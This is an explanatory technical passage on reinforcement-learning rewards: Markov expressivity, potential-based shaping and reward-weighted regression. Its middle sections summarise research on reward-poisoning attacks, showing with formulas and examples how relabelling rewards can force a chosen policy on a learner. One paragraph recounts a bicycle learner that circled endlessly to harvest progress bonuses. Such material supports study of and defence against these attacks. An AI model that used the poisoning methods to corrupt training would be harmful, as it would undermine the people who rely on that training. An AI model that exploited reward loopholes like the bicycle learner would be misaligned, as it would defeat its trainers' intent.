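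For longer episodes, we can count how often each transition occurs in each trajectory, discounting each occurrence if the task uses discounting. A Markov reward function can reproduce the labels if and only if every weighting of the trajectories that makes the transition counts sum to zero also makes the labels sum to zero. In the two-step example, the weights are +1 for the two unmixed trajectories and −1 for the two mixed ones. The restriction tightens quickly as episodes get longer. An episode with ten two-way choices, where both actions always lead to the same next state, has 1,024 possible trajectories, but a Markov reward function can vary their returns in only 11 independent ways.

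### A match at every policy, but never the same one

At any given policy, some Markov reward function still gives the same average gradient as the mixed-trajectory labels. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of choosing action 1 in the first and second states. After a first action of 1, the expected label is $1-q$, the chance that the second action differs. After a first action of 2, it is $q$. The policy's second choice does not depend on its first action, so the average gradient for that choice depends only on the label averaged over first actions, which is $1-p$ for action 1 and $p$ for action 2. Using these four numbers as rewards therefore gives the same average update, consistent with the one-step proof.

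| Policy | Rewards in the first state (action 1, action 2) | Rewards in the second state (action 1, action 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $p=0.6$, $q=0.3$ | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| $p=0.3$, $q=0.6$ | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| $p=0.5$, $q=0.5$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The labels push the first policy towards action 1 followed by action 2, and the second policy towards action 2 followed by action 1. A reward function fixed at the first policy's numbers would push the second policy in the wrong direction in both states.

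In a single run, the frozen reward can still lead to the same final policy as the labels, even though no Markov reward matches the whole table. For example, if the policy has separate logits for each state and starts at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, training with either one leads to action 1 and then action 2, although the step sizes differ along the way.

### What Markov rewards can express

Exact numbers are a strict standard, and a trainer may only need the reward to put behaviour in the right order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this weaker requirement in environments with finitely many states and actions. They define a task in three ways:

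- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other deterministic policy is worse;
- a partial ordering of policies by their expected return from the start state;
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

For each type, they prove that some task in some environment cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. Their main example is the mixed task, which they liken to the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both"). If both mixed trajectories had higher returns than both unmixed ones, the mixed returns would also have a higher sum, but by the equation above the two sums are equal.

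For policies, the obstacle is that under a Markov reward function, whether an action is optimal in a state does not depend on which optimal actions the policy takes in other states. Each state has a set of optimal actions, and every policy that always chooses from these sets is optimal. If both mixed policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the unmixed policies are optimal too. The same happens in a grid world where the state is the agent's position and the task is to keep moving in any single direction. All four directions must be optimal in every square, so an agent that keeps changing direction is also optimal.

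A task with just one acceptable deterministic policy doesn't have this problem. Skalse and Abate note that some Markov reward function always makes such a policy optimal. Paying 0 for its actions and −1 for all others is enough. (Abel and colleagues' counterexample with a single acceptable policy relies on a state that the policy never reaches, where the reward cannot affect the return.)

The lists also let us count the sets that a Markov reward can reproduce. In the two-step example, 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies are the exact set of optimal policies for some Markov reward. In an environment with three actions and four states that every policy visits, a pair of deterministic policies qualifies only if the two policies differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 of the 3,240 pairs.

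Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. It works because a policy's expected return is a linear function of the rewards: one multiplies each state-action pair's reward by how often the policy is expected to visit the pair, discounted, and adds up. The conditions on the returns are then linear equations and inequalities, and a linear program can look for rewards that satisfy them with the largest possible margin $\epsilon$. For the mixed task on trajectories, the program requires

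$$G(1,2)=G(2,1),\qquad G(1,2)\ge G(1,1)+\epsilon,\qquad G(2,1)\ge G(2,2)+\epsilon.$$

Adding the two inequalities and using the equation for Markov returns gives $\epsilon\le 0$, so the program reports that no reward function works.

The algorithm compares a set of acceptable policies only with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. This is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved into an optimal one by changing one state at a time, and doing so must pass through one of these neighbours. If the neighbours are all worse than the acceptable policies, so are all other unacceptable policies. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, provided the rewards may be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem in which the rewards can take only finitely many values is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is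 known or expected.

In experiments, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, usually in an environment with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on them. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function, so failures also occur outside specially built examples. The share of sets with a reward function fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or less alike. It was higher under a looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one. In the two-step example, a reward of 1 for each use of action 1 gives returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0. This separates three acceptable policies from the fourth, although no Markov reward makes exactly those three optimal. For the mixed task, no reward function meets even the looser criterion.

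A reward function that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same two actions have opposite effects. The acceptable behaviour keeps the agent in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second. If rewards depend only on the state, each environment has a suitable reward function, but no single function works in both.

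One way around these limits is to use several rewards, set a minimum for each, and accept any policy that meets them all, as Miura does in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). In a version of the mixed task that runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the first reward is 1 for each use of action 2 and the second is −1. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of uses must lie between 2 and 8. Always taking action 2 gives 10, never taking it gives 0, and both mixed policies fall within the range. Miura proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards and minimums picks out that set, as long as no acceptable policy visits state-action pairs exactly as often as an unacceptable one. But this doesn't give the trainer a replacement reward function. A policy gradient multiplies each term by one number, and Skalse and Abate prove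 that a single Markov reward can reproduce the policy ranking from a combination of several rewards only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum.

### Why language models escape the limit

The two-step table fails only because the second state doesn't record the first action. If it did, there would be two possible second states, one for each first action, and the reward for the last action could equal the label.

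In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) applied this to tasks where the state is incomplete. In one, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure is worth anything, but the state gives only the agent's position. The researchers trained a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, to predict rewards that sum to each trajectory's label. They then gave the agent both the predicted reward and the network's summary. The agent needs the summary because a policy that sees only its position cannot act differently once it has the key. Across their tasks, agents trained this way matched or exceeded the performance of agents with direct access to the hidden information.

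A language model needs no added summary, because its state is already the whole text so far, or prefix. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the state of a conversational agent as the history of its conversations. Two different complete responses always differ in their last token or in the prefix before it. A Markov reward function can therefore reproduce any set of labels by assigning 0 to every token except the last, and the response's label to the last token. For example, if a trainer lowers the label of one reply to "What is 17 × 3?" from 1 to 0.2, the old reward function with that one exception added reproduces the edited labels.

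This holds only if the label is a fixed function of the text. When two raters give the same response different labels, the reward function can reproduce only the average. A GRPO coefficient depends on the other replies in the group, so the same text can receive different coefficients in different batches. People's judgements of the same text may also vary. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rewards people gave depended on the learner's whole policy, not just its latest action. If a system drops or compresses old text to save memory, two different histories can become the same state, and the two-step problem returns.

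With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a trainer labels a tiny fraction of them. If the reward function can be any table, infinitely many reward functions agree with those labels but differ from one another on every other response.

### Relabelling a fixed dataset

In many reinforcement learning datasets, each record is a single step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An edited label in such a dataset belongs to one state-action pair, so there is no need to divide a trajectory's label among its steps.

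Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, asked what an attacker could achieve by changing only the reward numbers in such a dataset. Their first victim is a *tabular* learner, one that keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair. It estimates the transition probabilities from the records, fits a reward function by least squares, and then computes the optimal policy for the estimated environment. With separate entries, the least-squares fit is just an average:

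$$\hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{n(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)} r_t,$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records for that pair. Raising one label by $\delta$ raises the learner's reward for the pair by $\delta/n(s,a)$ and changes nothing else it has estimated. For this learner, editing labels is exactly editing the reward function.

Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can make any deterministic policy uniquely optimal by relabelling rewards. They set the desired Q-values to $\varepsilon$ for the target action in each state and 0 for every other action, so every state has value $\varepsilon$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward is the Q-value minus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, so target actions need a reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and all others need $-\gamma\varepsilon$. The attacker replaces the recorded rewards with these values.

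Cheaper edits usually exist. Let $Q^0$ be the optimal Q-values under the original labels and $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy. The cost depends on how far the target falls short in its worst state, plus the margin $\varepsilon$ by which it has to win:

$$\Delta=\max_s\Big[\max_{a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^0(s,a)-Q^0(s,\pi^\dagger(s))+\varepsilon\Big]_+ ,$$

where the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. If $T$ is the number of records, $n_{\min}$ the smallest number for any state-action pair, and the cost is the $\alpha$-norm of the changes (the sum of their sizes for $\alpha=1$, ordinary Euclidean length for $\alpha=2$), then

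$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\;\le\;\text{lowest cost}\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

Their smallest example has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the dataset has one record for each state-action pair. Staying forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the learner to prefer moving to staying by a margin of 1 in both states.

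| | Original label | Edited label | Original Q-value | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The smallest edit, measured by Euclidean norm, swaps the rewards. When the target is to move everywhere, the gap between the two Q-values equals the gap between the two rewards, which has to go from −1 to +1. Splitting this change equally between the two labels minimizes the norm, which is 2 over all four records. Here $\Delta=2$, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The rewards from the feasibility proof, 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying, also work but give an edit with a norm of about 2.7.

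An edit can be much harder to notice than a swap. In a grid world, Ma and colleagues wanted the learner to take a short route through two squares that each carried a 10-point penalty, rather than a longer route around them. The smallest total change that achieved this altered one label, adding 3.27 to the reward for choosing "up" after reaching the goal. The learner could then collect that reward repeatedly, so the benefit of arriving sooner outweighed the two penalties.

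Rakhsha and colleagues extended the analysis to learners that collect their own data. In their attack, the attacker leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and lowers the rewards for other actions where necessary. The attacker has less to change as the learner comes to follow the target policy.

An attacker who watches the learner can give the same transition different labels at different times, which no single reward function can do. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values after every step. A *non-adaptive* edit depends only on the state, action and next state, so it is an ordinary change to the reward function. An *adaptive* edit also depends on the learner's current table. The paper's upper bound on the number of steps a non-adaptive attack needs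 grows exponentially with the number of states. Its adaptive method needs only polynomially many steps if the attacker targets few enough states and may make large enough edits.

Zhang and colleagues also give limits on the size of each edit. In the two-state example, their formulas imply that the attack must fail if no label may change by more than 0.05, and that it can succeed if labels may change by more than 0.95. For a fixed reward function, the exact threshold is 0.5, where moving begins to earn more than staying.

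### What fails for a neural network

Ma and colleagues' result requires a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so an edit to one label also changes other estimates. Suppose a learner has three actions described by a single feature with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and it estimates each reward as one weight times the feature. Relabelling cannot make the middle action strictly the best. Giving it a label of 1,000 would raise the weight, which would increase the third action's estimate even more.

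*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for learners of this linear kind, in environments where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features. A convex program finds the largest margin by which the target actions can beat all others in the states the target policy visits, while keeping the rewards for the target actions unchanged and limiting the size of the weights. If the margin is positive, an attacker can impose the policy with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, no attack within that limit works against every standard learner. The tabular case is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

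They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using features that a neural network had learned. When the program predicted success, the victim adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. Learning the features again for the same task could reverse the prediction, so whether a label edit works can depend on how the network represents the task. The theory covers the learned representation and gives no guarantee for the original environment.

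The tabular proof also assumes that every state-action pair appears in the data at least once. Real datasets have gaps, and algorithms that learn from fixed data usually handle them with *pessimism*, which penalises actions that lead away from what the data cover. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the reward labels in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Several pessimistic algorithms still learned good policies on many of the datasets, whereas negating the labels in the two-state example would make a tabular learner with full data move instead of stay. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot hops forward, policies trained on wrong rewards often did better than direct imitation of the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards.

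Li, Misra and colleagues explain that pessimism rewards staying within the data, which are often biased towards good behaviour. In one grid world, recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the goal could remain there, so long trajectories were mostly successful. The pessimistic learner treated anything past the end of a recording as bad, so it headed for the goal under all three kinds of wrong label. In effect, the algorithm assigns its own low rewards where there are no data, and these can outweigh the trainer's edits. They warn that the data can also be biased against good behaviour, in which case even correct labels may not produce the intended behaviour.

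Finally, Ma and colleagues' learner computes the exact optimum for its estimated rewards, which a network trained by gradient steps rarely reaches. For this reason, Skalse and Abate argue that a reward function should also rank imperfect policies correctly. This matters in the grid world with one edited label, where the new route is optimal only for a learner that keeps choosing "up" at the goal. A learner that had not yet discovered this reward would still prefer the original route.

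## Which changes to the reward leave the learned policy unchanged?

If one reward function reproduces a set of edited labels, many others train the policy in the same way. The main ones differ from it by *potential-based shaping*, which adds rewards that cancel over a trajectory and leaves every action's advantage unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number keeps the best policy but changes the size of each update. Most other changes can alter which policy is best, including some that keep all the labels in the same order.

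### Bonuses that cancel

Trainers often add rewards for partial progress, because a reward that comes only at the end gives a learner little guidance. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this can go wrong. A bicycle starts on a road with four positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal from the last position gives 100. The trainer then adds 3 for each step towards the goal, so a step forward gives 2, a step back gives −1, and a round trip gives 1. Without discounting, a rider who repeats the round trip and never reaches the goal can accumulate more than 100. The slides quote a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

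Charging 3 for each step back solves the problem, because a round trip then loses 2, as it did before the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in general form. The trainer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each transition:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

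Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the added terms telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each state in between adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. In a task that ends, the trainer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the return from a state falls by that state's potential, whatever the policy does next, and so for any policy

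$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s),\qquad V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad A'(s,a)=A(s,a).$$

Shaping does not change the advantage, which is the coefficient in the policy gradient, so it leaves the average update unchanged at every policy. It also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

In the arithmetic example, suppose the trainer gives the state after the opening "work" a potential of 2 and every other state 0. The reward for working then rises by 2, and the reward for the number that follows falls by 2, whether it is right or wrong, so the Q-value of working is still 0.8. After working, a right number now gets a reward of −1 and a wrong one −2, but their advantages are still +0.2 and −0.8.

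The cancellation depends on how episodes end and on the discount factor. If the reply hits a length limit straight after "work", the model keeps the 2 points. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, require a potential of zero wherever training cuts an episode short. The discount factor in the shaping term also has to match the learner's own. If the trainer shapes with 0.9 but adds up rewards without discounting, working gains 1.8 and then loses 2, a net penalty of 0.2. Giving a final state its own potential adds a reward for ending there. For example, a potential of 0.6 on the state after declining would raise the return for declining to 0.9 and make it the best opening.

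Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, shaping of this form is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without knowledge of the environment. Other changes may still preserve them in a particular environment.

### The policy's own value as the potential

One choice of potential turns the reward into something familiar. If $\Phi$ is the value function $V$ of the current policy, the expected shaped reward for an action is

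$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big]=Q(s,a)-V(s)=A(s,a).$$

Every state then has a value of zero, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Under the original reward in the arithmetic example, the value is 0.5 in the opening state, 0.4 after a guess, and 0.8 after working.

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
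|---|---|---|---|
| Open with a guess | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Open by working | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Decline | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Right number after a guess | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Wrong number after a guess | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right number after working | 1 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Wrong number after working | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The last column contains the advantages that the trainer used as coefficients before editing them. Using coefficients as rewards, as in the one-step proof, is therefore potential-based shaping when the coefficients are the advantages of an existing reward function. After the policy changes, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 are no longer its values, but they are still a valid potential, so the seven shaped rewards still give the same average update as the original reward function. By contrast, the reward that matches a supervised step stops matching it once the policy changes, because that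 step does not come from a fixed reward function.

Shaping does change the gradient estimate from a single sample. If the trainer multiplies each term by the sampled return from that step onward, shaping lowers the multiplier by $\Phi(s)$ in every sample, exactly as a baseline would. With the potential in the table, the multiplier on the opening of a right guess falls from 1 to 0.5. A potential of −10 on the opening state would raise it to 11 and make the gradient estimate much noisier. Shaping can therefore change where a particular training run ends, as a baseline can.

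Schulman and colleagues reduce this noise by discounting later shaped rewards by an extra factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, the sum is the ordinary return minus a baseline, and its average is correct for any potential. At $\lambda=0$, only the immediate shaped reward counts, so an opening gets the same coefficient whether the number after it turns out right or wrong. This is much less noisy, but when $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the value function used as the potential can bias the coefficient. At $\lambda=0$, for example, if the estimate for the state after working were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the coefficient for working would be 0 instead of +0.3.

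### Shaping as a different starting point

Some learners keep a table of estimated Q-values and have no separate policy network. For them, shaping is the same as starting from different estimates, as Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. After each step with reward $r$, a Q-learner with learning rate $\alpha$ makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

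Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, while another receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every table entry for state $s$. Both learners' updates contain the terms $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which come from the reward for the first learner and from the table for the second. If the two learners have the same experiences, their tables therefore change by the same amounts at every step.

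In the two-state example, the discount factor is 0.9 and moving gives a reward of 0. Suppose the second state has a potential of 10 and the first has a potential of 0. When a shaped learner whose table starts at 0 moves to the second state, it gets a shaping reward of $0.9\times10-0=9$, so the bracketed term in its update is 9. An unshaped learner that starts with 10 in the second state's entries and 0 in the first's computes $0+0.9\times10-0$, which is also 9.

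The two tables differ by $\Phi(s)$, so the learners behave alike only if their choice of action depends solely on the differences between Q-values within a state. The usual rules meet this condition, such as taking the action with the highest Q-value, with or without occasional random actions. Wiewiora extended the result to related table-based methods. In August 2026, Bahrpeyma restated these conditions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and warned against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values.

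Shaping can still greatly change how fast a learner finds the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid world. This ought to be the best possible guidance, since each optimal action then earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less. A learner that started with Q-values of 0 improved quickly but took much longer to settle. Learners that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. A learner that starts too high has to try every action before it can tell which is best, while one that starts too low may keep repeating the first action it tried.

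### Potentials that change during training

In practice, the potential often comes from an estimate that improves as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change over time, provided that the trainer uses each state's potential at the time the learner is there:

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ is the time of arrival in $s$ and $t'$ the time of arrival in $s'$. The sum still telescopes, and the return falls by $\Phi(s_0,t_0)$, so the optimal policies are the same even if the potential never settles. A reward label that changes from one visit to the next therefore doesn't always mean a changed task.

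This kind of shaping is not equivalent to any initial Q-table, because a table filled in before training cannot reflect later changes in the potential. After such a change, a learner trained with shaping and one started from such a table may rank the actions in a state differently and so explore differently. Devlin and Kudenko show that this difference is temporary when only one agent is learning and the standard conditions for convergence hold.

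Bahrpeyma points out that stored data can break the result. Suppose a state had a potential of 3 when the learner passed through it, and the trainer later raises it to 5. If the trainer updates the amount added for arriving but not the amount subtracted for leaving, every stored path through that state gains 2 points (ignoring discounting). Recalculating both with the current potential restores the cancellation. Bahrpeyma also argues that if the potential depends on the learner's own weights or stored data, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those quantities, and can't be assumed to hold for the original environment. The theorem also doesn't cover how well a neural network will learn from rewards that keep changing.

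### Which reward functions look the same

Shaping leaves the advantages unchanged, but a trainer may care about something else, such as the returns or the best policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions are indistinguishable by each of these standards, assuming unlimited data and a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions.

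These results cover two kinds of softmax policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its estimated value. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A$ is the advantage under an optimal policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. A *maximum causal entropy* policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

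The examples below treat the model's accuracy after each opening as a fixed fact about the environment.

| What has to stay the same | Changes that preserve it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Moving reward between an action's possible next states, with the same average | An action with two equally likely outcomes pays 2 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Declining pays 0.3 or 0.7, since working is worth 0.8 |
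| Softmax-type policy | Potential-based shaping, and moves between next states | Opening with "work" earns 2, and the next token costs 2 |
| Returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state | A two-token reply earns 0 then 1, or 0.5 then 0.5, if the first token always earns the extra 0.5 and the second always repays it |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Two replies score 1 and 0, or 6 and 5 |

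The returns and comparisons also don't depend on rewards for transitions that can never occur. The proof for Q-values rearranges the equation that defines them to show that the expected reward for an action equals its Q-value minus the discounted expected value of the next state. The Q-values therefore determine that expected reward, but not how it is divided among the possible next states.

The second and third rows differ in how much the trainer can change the reward. For example, raising the reward for declining from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves working as the best opening, but a Boltzmann-rational policy with $\beta=1$ would decline 35% of the time instead of 27%.

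In the last row, the noise in the rater's choices makes the comparisons more informative. Skalse and colleagues assume that a rater chooses the worse trajectory more often when the two returns are closer. With $\beta=1$, the rater prefers the better trajectory 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. These percentages therefore show how far apart the returns are, but not whether a constant was added to both. If the rater always chose the better trajectory, the comparisons would show only which return was higher. Comparisons of short fragments show even more about the reward, because a fragment can end before the shaping terms have cancelled.

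A lemma in the same paper shows that the advantages of a single policy determine the reward function up to shaping and moving reward between next states. Neither of these changes the advantages of any other policy, so two Markov reward functions that give every action the same advantage under one policy do so under all policies. If they match at one point in training, they match throughout. The mixed-trajectory labels needed a new matching reward for each policy because no Markov reward function had produced them.

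### Edits that look harmless

The arithmetic example shows how much some routine edits to reward labels differ in their effects. The table gives the expected total reward for each opening.

| Edit | Guess | Work | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Subtract 0.5 from every reply's total | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Double every reward | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Subtract 0.6 for every token | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
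| Take the square root of every reward | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Subtracting 0.5 from every total reward doesn't change the average policy gradient, though it can matter for imitation weighted by reward. Doubling every reward doubles all the advantages and therefore the whole gradient. With plain gradient steps, this is the same as doubling the learning rate. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which cancels the doubling, apart from its penalty term.

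Rescaling the reward changes more than the speed of learning if the objective also contains a term of fixed size, such as a bonus for randomness or a penalty for leaving a reference policy, because larger rewards count for more against that term. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find that rescaling preserves the optimal policies but not the softmax-type policies. For a Boltzmann-rational policy with $\beta=1$, multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the probability of choosing work as the first action from 44% to 98%. Doubling the rewards for only some prompts can also matter in a shared network, because those prompts then have more influence wherever two prompts push the network's parameters in different directions.

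If 0.6 is subtracted per token, the best opening is to decline, because declining takes one token and the other openings take two. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko show that it is the same as shaping with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. But when episodes end, the final potential has to be zero, so adding a constant at each step rewards or penalizes longer episodes.

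The square root keeps all the labels in order, and working is still the best opening in the table, but declining now ranks above guessing. If working succeeded only half the time, its expected reward would be 0.5 and declining would become the best choice. A simpler example is a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a 40% chance of 3, with nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 1 and 1.2, so the gamble is better. After taking the square root of each reward, they are 1 and about 0.69, so the sure reward is better. An increasing transformation preserves the order of single outcomes, but the policy is trained on averages, which also depend on the gaps between outcomes. This reversal cannot happen if the labels take only two values, such as 0 and 1, because any increasing transformation of two values is equivalent to rescaling them and adding a constant. With three or more values, compressing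 scores or replacing them with ranks can change the task.

Finally, a trainer may move credit between tokens without changing a reply's total. For a language model, this is potential-based shaping if the text so far determines each adjustment. The potential of a piece of text is then the running total of the adjustments, which returns to zero at the end. If an adjustment depends on later tokens, the edit can stop the model from learning the right answer. Suppose the trainer sees that the final number is right and splits the reply's 1 point into 1.5 for the opening and −0.5 for the number, but leaves wrong replies at 0. Each token's coefficient is the return from that token onward, so a right number gets −0.5 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the right number less likely. If the trainer had instead added 1.5 to every opening and subtracted it at the number, a right number would have received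 −0.5 and a wrong one −1.5, and the model would still have learned to multiply. Bahrpeyma lists a similar condition for several newer kinds of shaping, which is that an adjustment must not depend on actions that come after it.

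## When does imitation weighted by reward reach the policy that reward maximisation reaches?

Subtracting 0.5 from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, but it can change what a policy learns by imitation. Trainers often combine the two methods by letting the policy act, giving more weight to the attempts that earned more reward, and training on those attempts as if they were demonstrations. This reaches the reward-maximising policy if the trainer weights each action by its expected return, fits the weighted data exactly, and repeats the process with fresh data from the new policy. With a fixed dataset, or with exponentially weighted data that the network cannot fit, training can settle on a worse policy.

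### Multiply and renormalise

Dayan and Hinton described the idea in 1997, and Peters and Schaal developed it for robot control in 2007 as *reward-weighted regression*. In each round, the trainer runs the current policy $\pi_n$ and looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely, counting each action in proportion to its return:

$$\pi_{n+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}\big[Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

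This is ordinary supervised learning on a dataset in which action $a$ appears in proportion to $\pi_n(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)$. Supervised learning copies the proportions in its data, so the new policy is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_n(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)}.$$

In the arithmetic example, the openings "guess", "work" and "decline" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and Q-values 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. If the model's accuracy after each opening stays fixed, one round of reward-weighted imitation changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.48 and 0.12 and raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.58.

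The gain is never negative. The average of the old Q-values under the new probabilities is $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/\mathbb{E}[Q]$, which exceeds the old average by the variance of the Q-values divided by their mean. Here the gain is 0.04/0.5, or 0.08. A policy that nearly always takes the same action has almost no variance in its Q-values, so it improves very slowly, even if that action is bad.

Steady improvement does not guarantee an optimal policy, but Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that reward-weighted regression reaches one under certain conditions. Rewards must be positive, the trainer must know the exact expected returns, and the policy must be able to assign any action probabilities in any state, which a neural network with shared weights cannot do. The proof covers continuous states and actions if they form a bounded,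 closed set and the rewards and transitions vary continuously. With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall in value also shrinks at least geometrically. An action with zero probability stays at zero, so the starting policy must give every action some probability.

The policy gradient is the first step of this fit. In the arithmetic example, the gradient of the weighted log-likelihood at the current policy is −0.05, +0.09 and −0.04 for the three logits, the same as the policy gradient. A policy-gradient trainer takes that step and then collects new data, while reward-weighted regression continues on the old data until the fit is complete. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) proves that when returns are not negative, any policy that fits the weighted data better than the current one also has a higher expected return, so stopping the fit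 partway still improves the policy.

### Constants matter and scale does not

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the first action always pays 1 more than the second.

| Rewards | Policy after one round | Rounds until the first action is 1,000 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 10 |
| 11 and 10 | 0.524, 0.476 | 73 |

The average policy gradient is the same in all three rows. In each round, reward-weighted regression multiplies the odds by the ratio of the rewards, so it slows down as the added constant grows but still reaches the same final policy. Doubling all rewards doubles the policy gradient but leaves the weighted imitation unchanged, because the normalisation cancels the factor. Potential-based shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state equally, so it acts like an added constant here.

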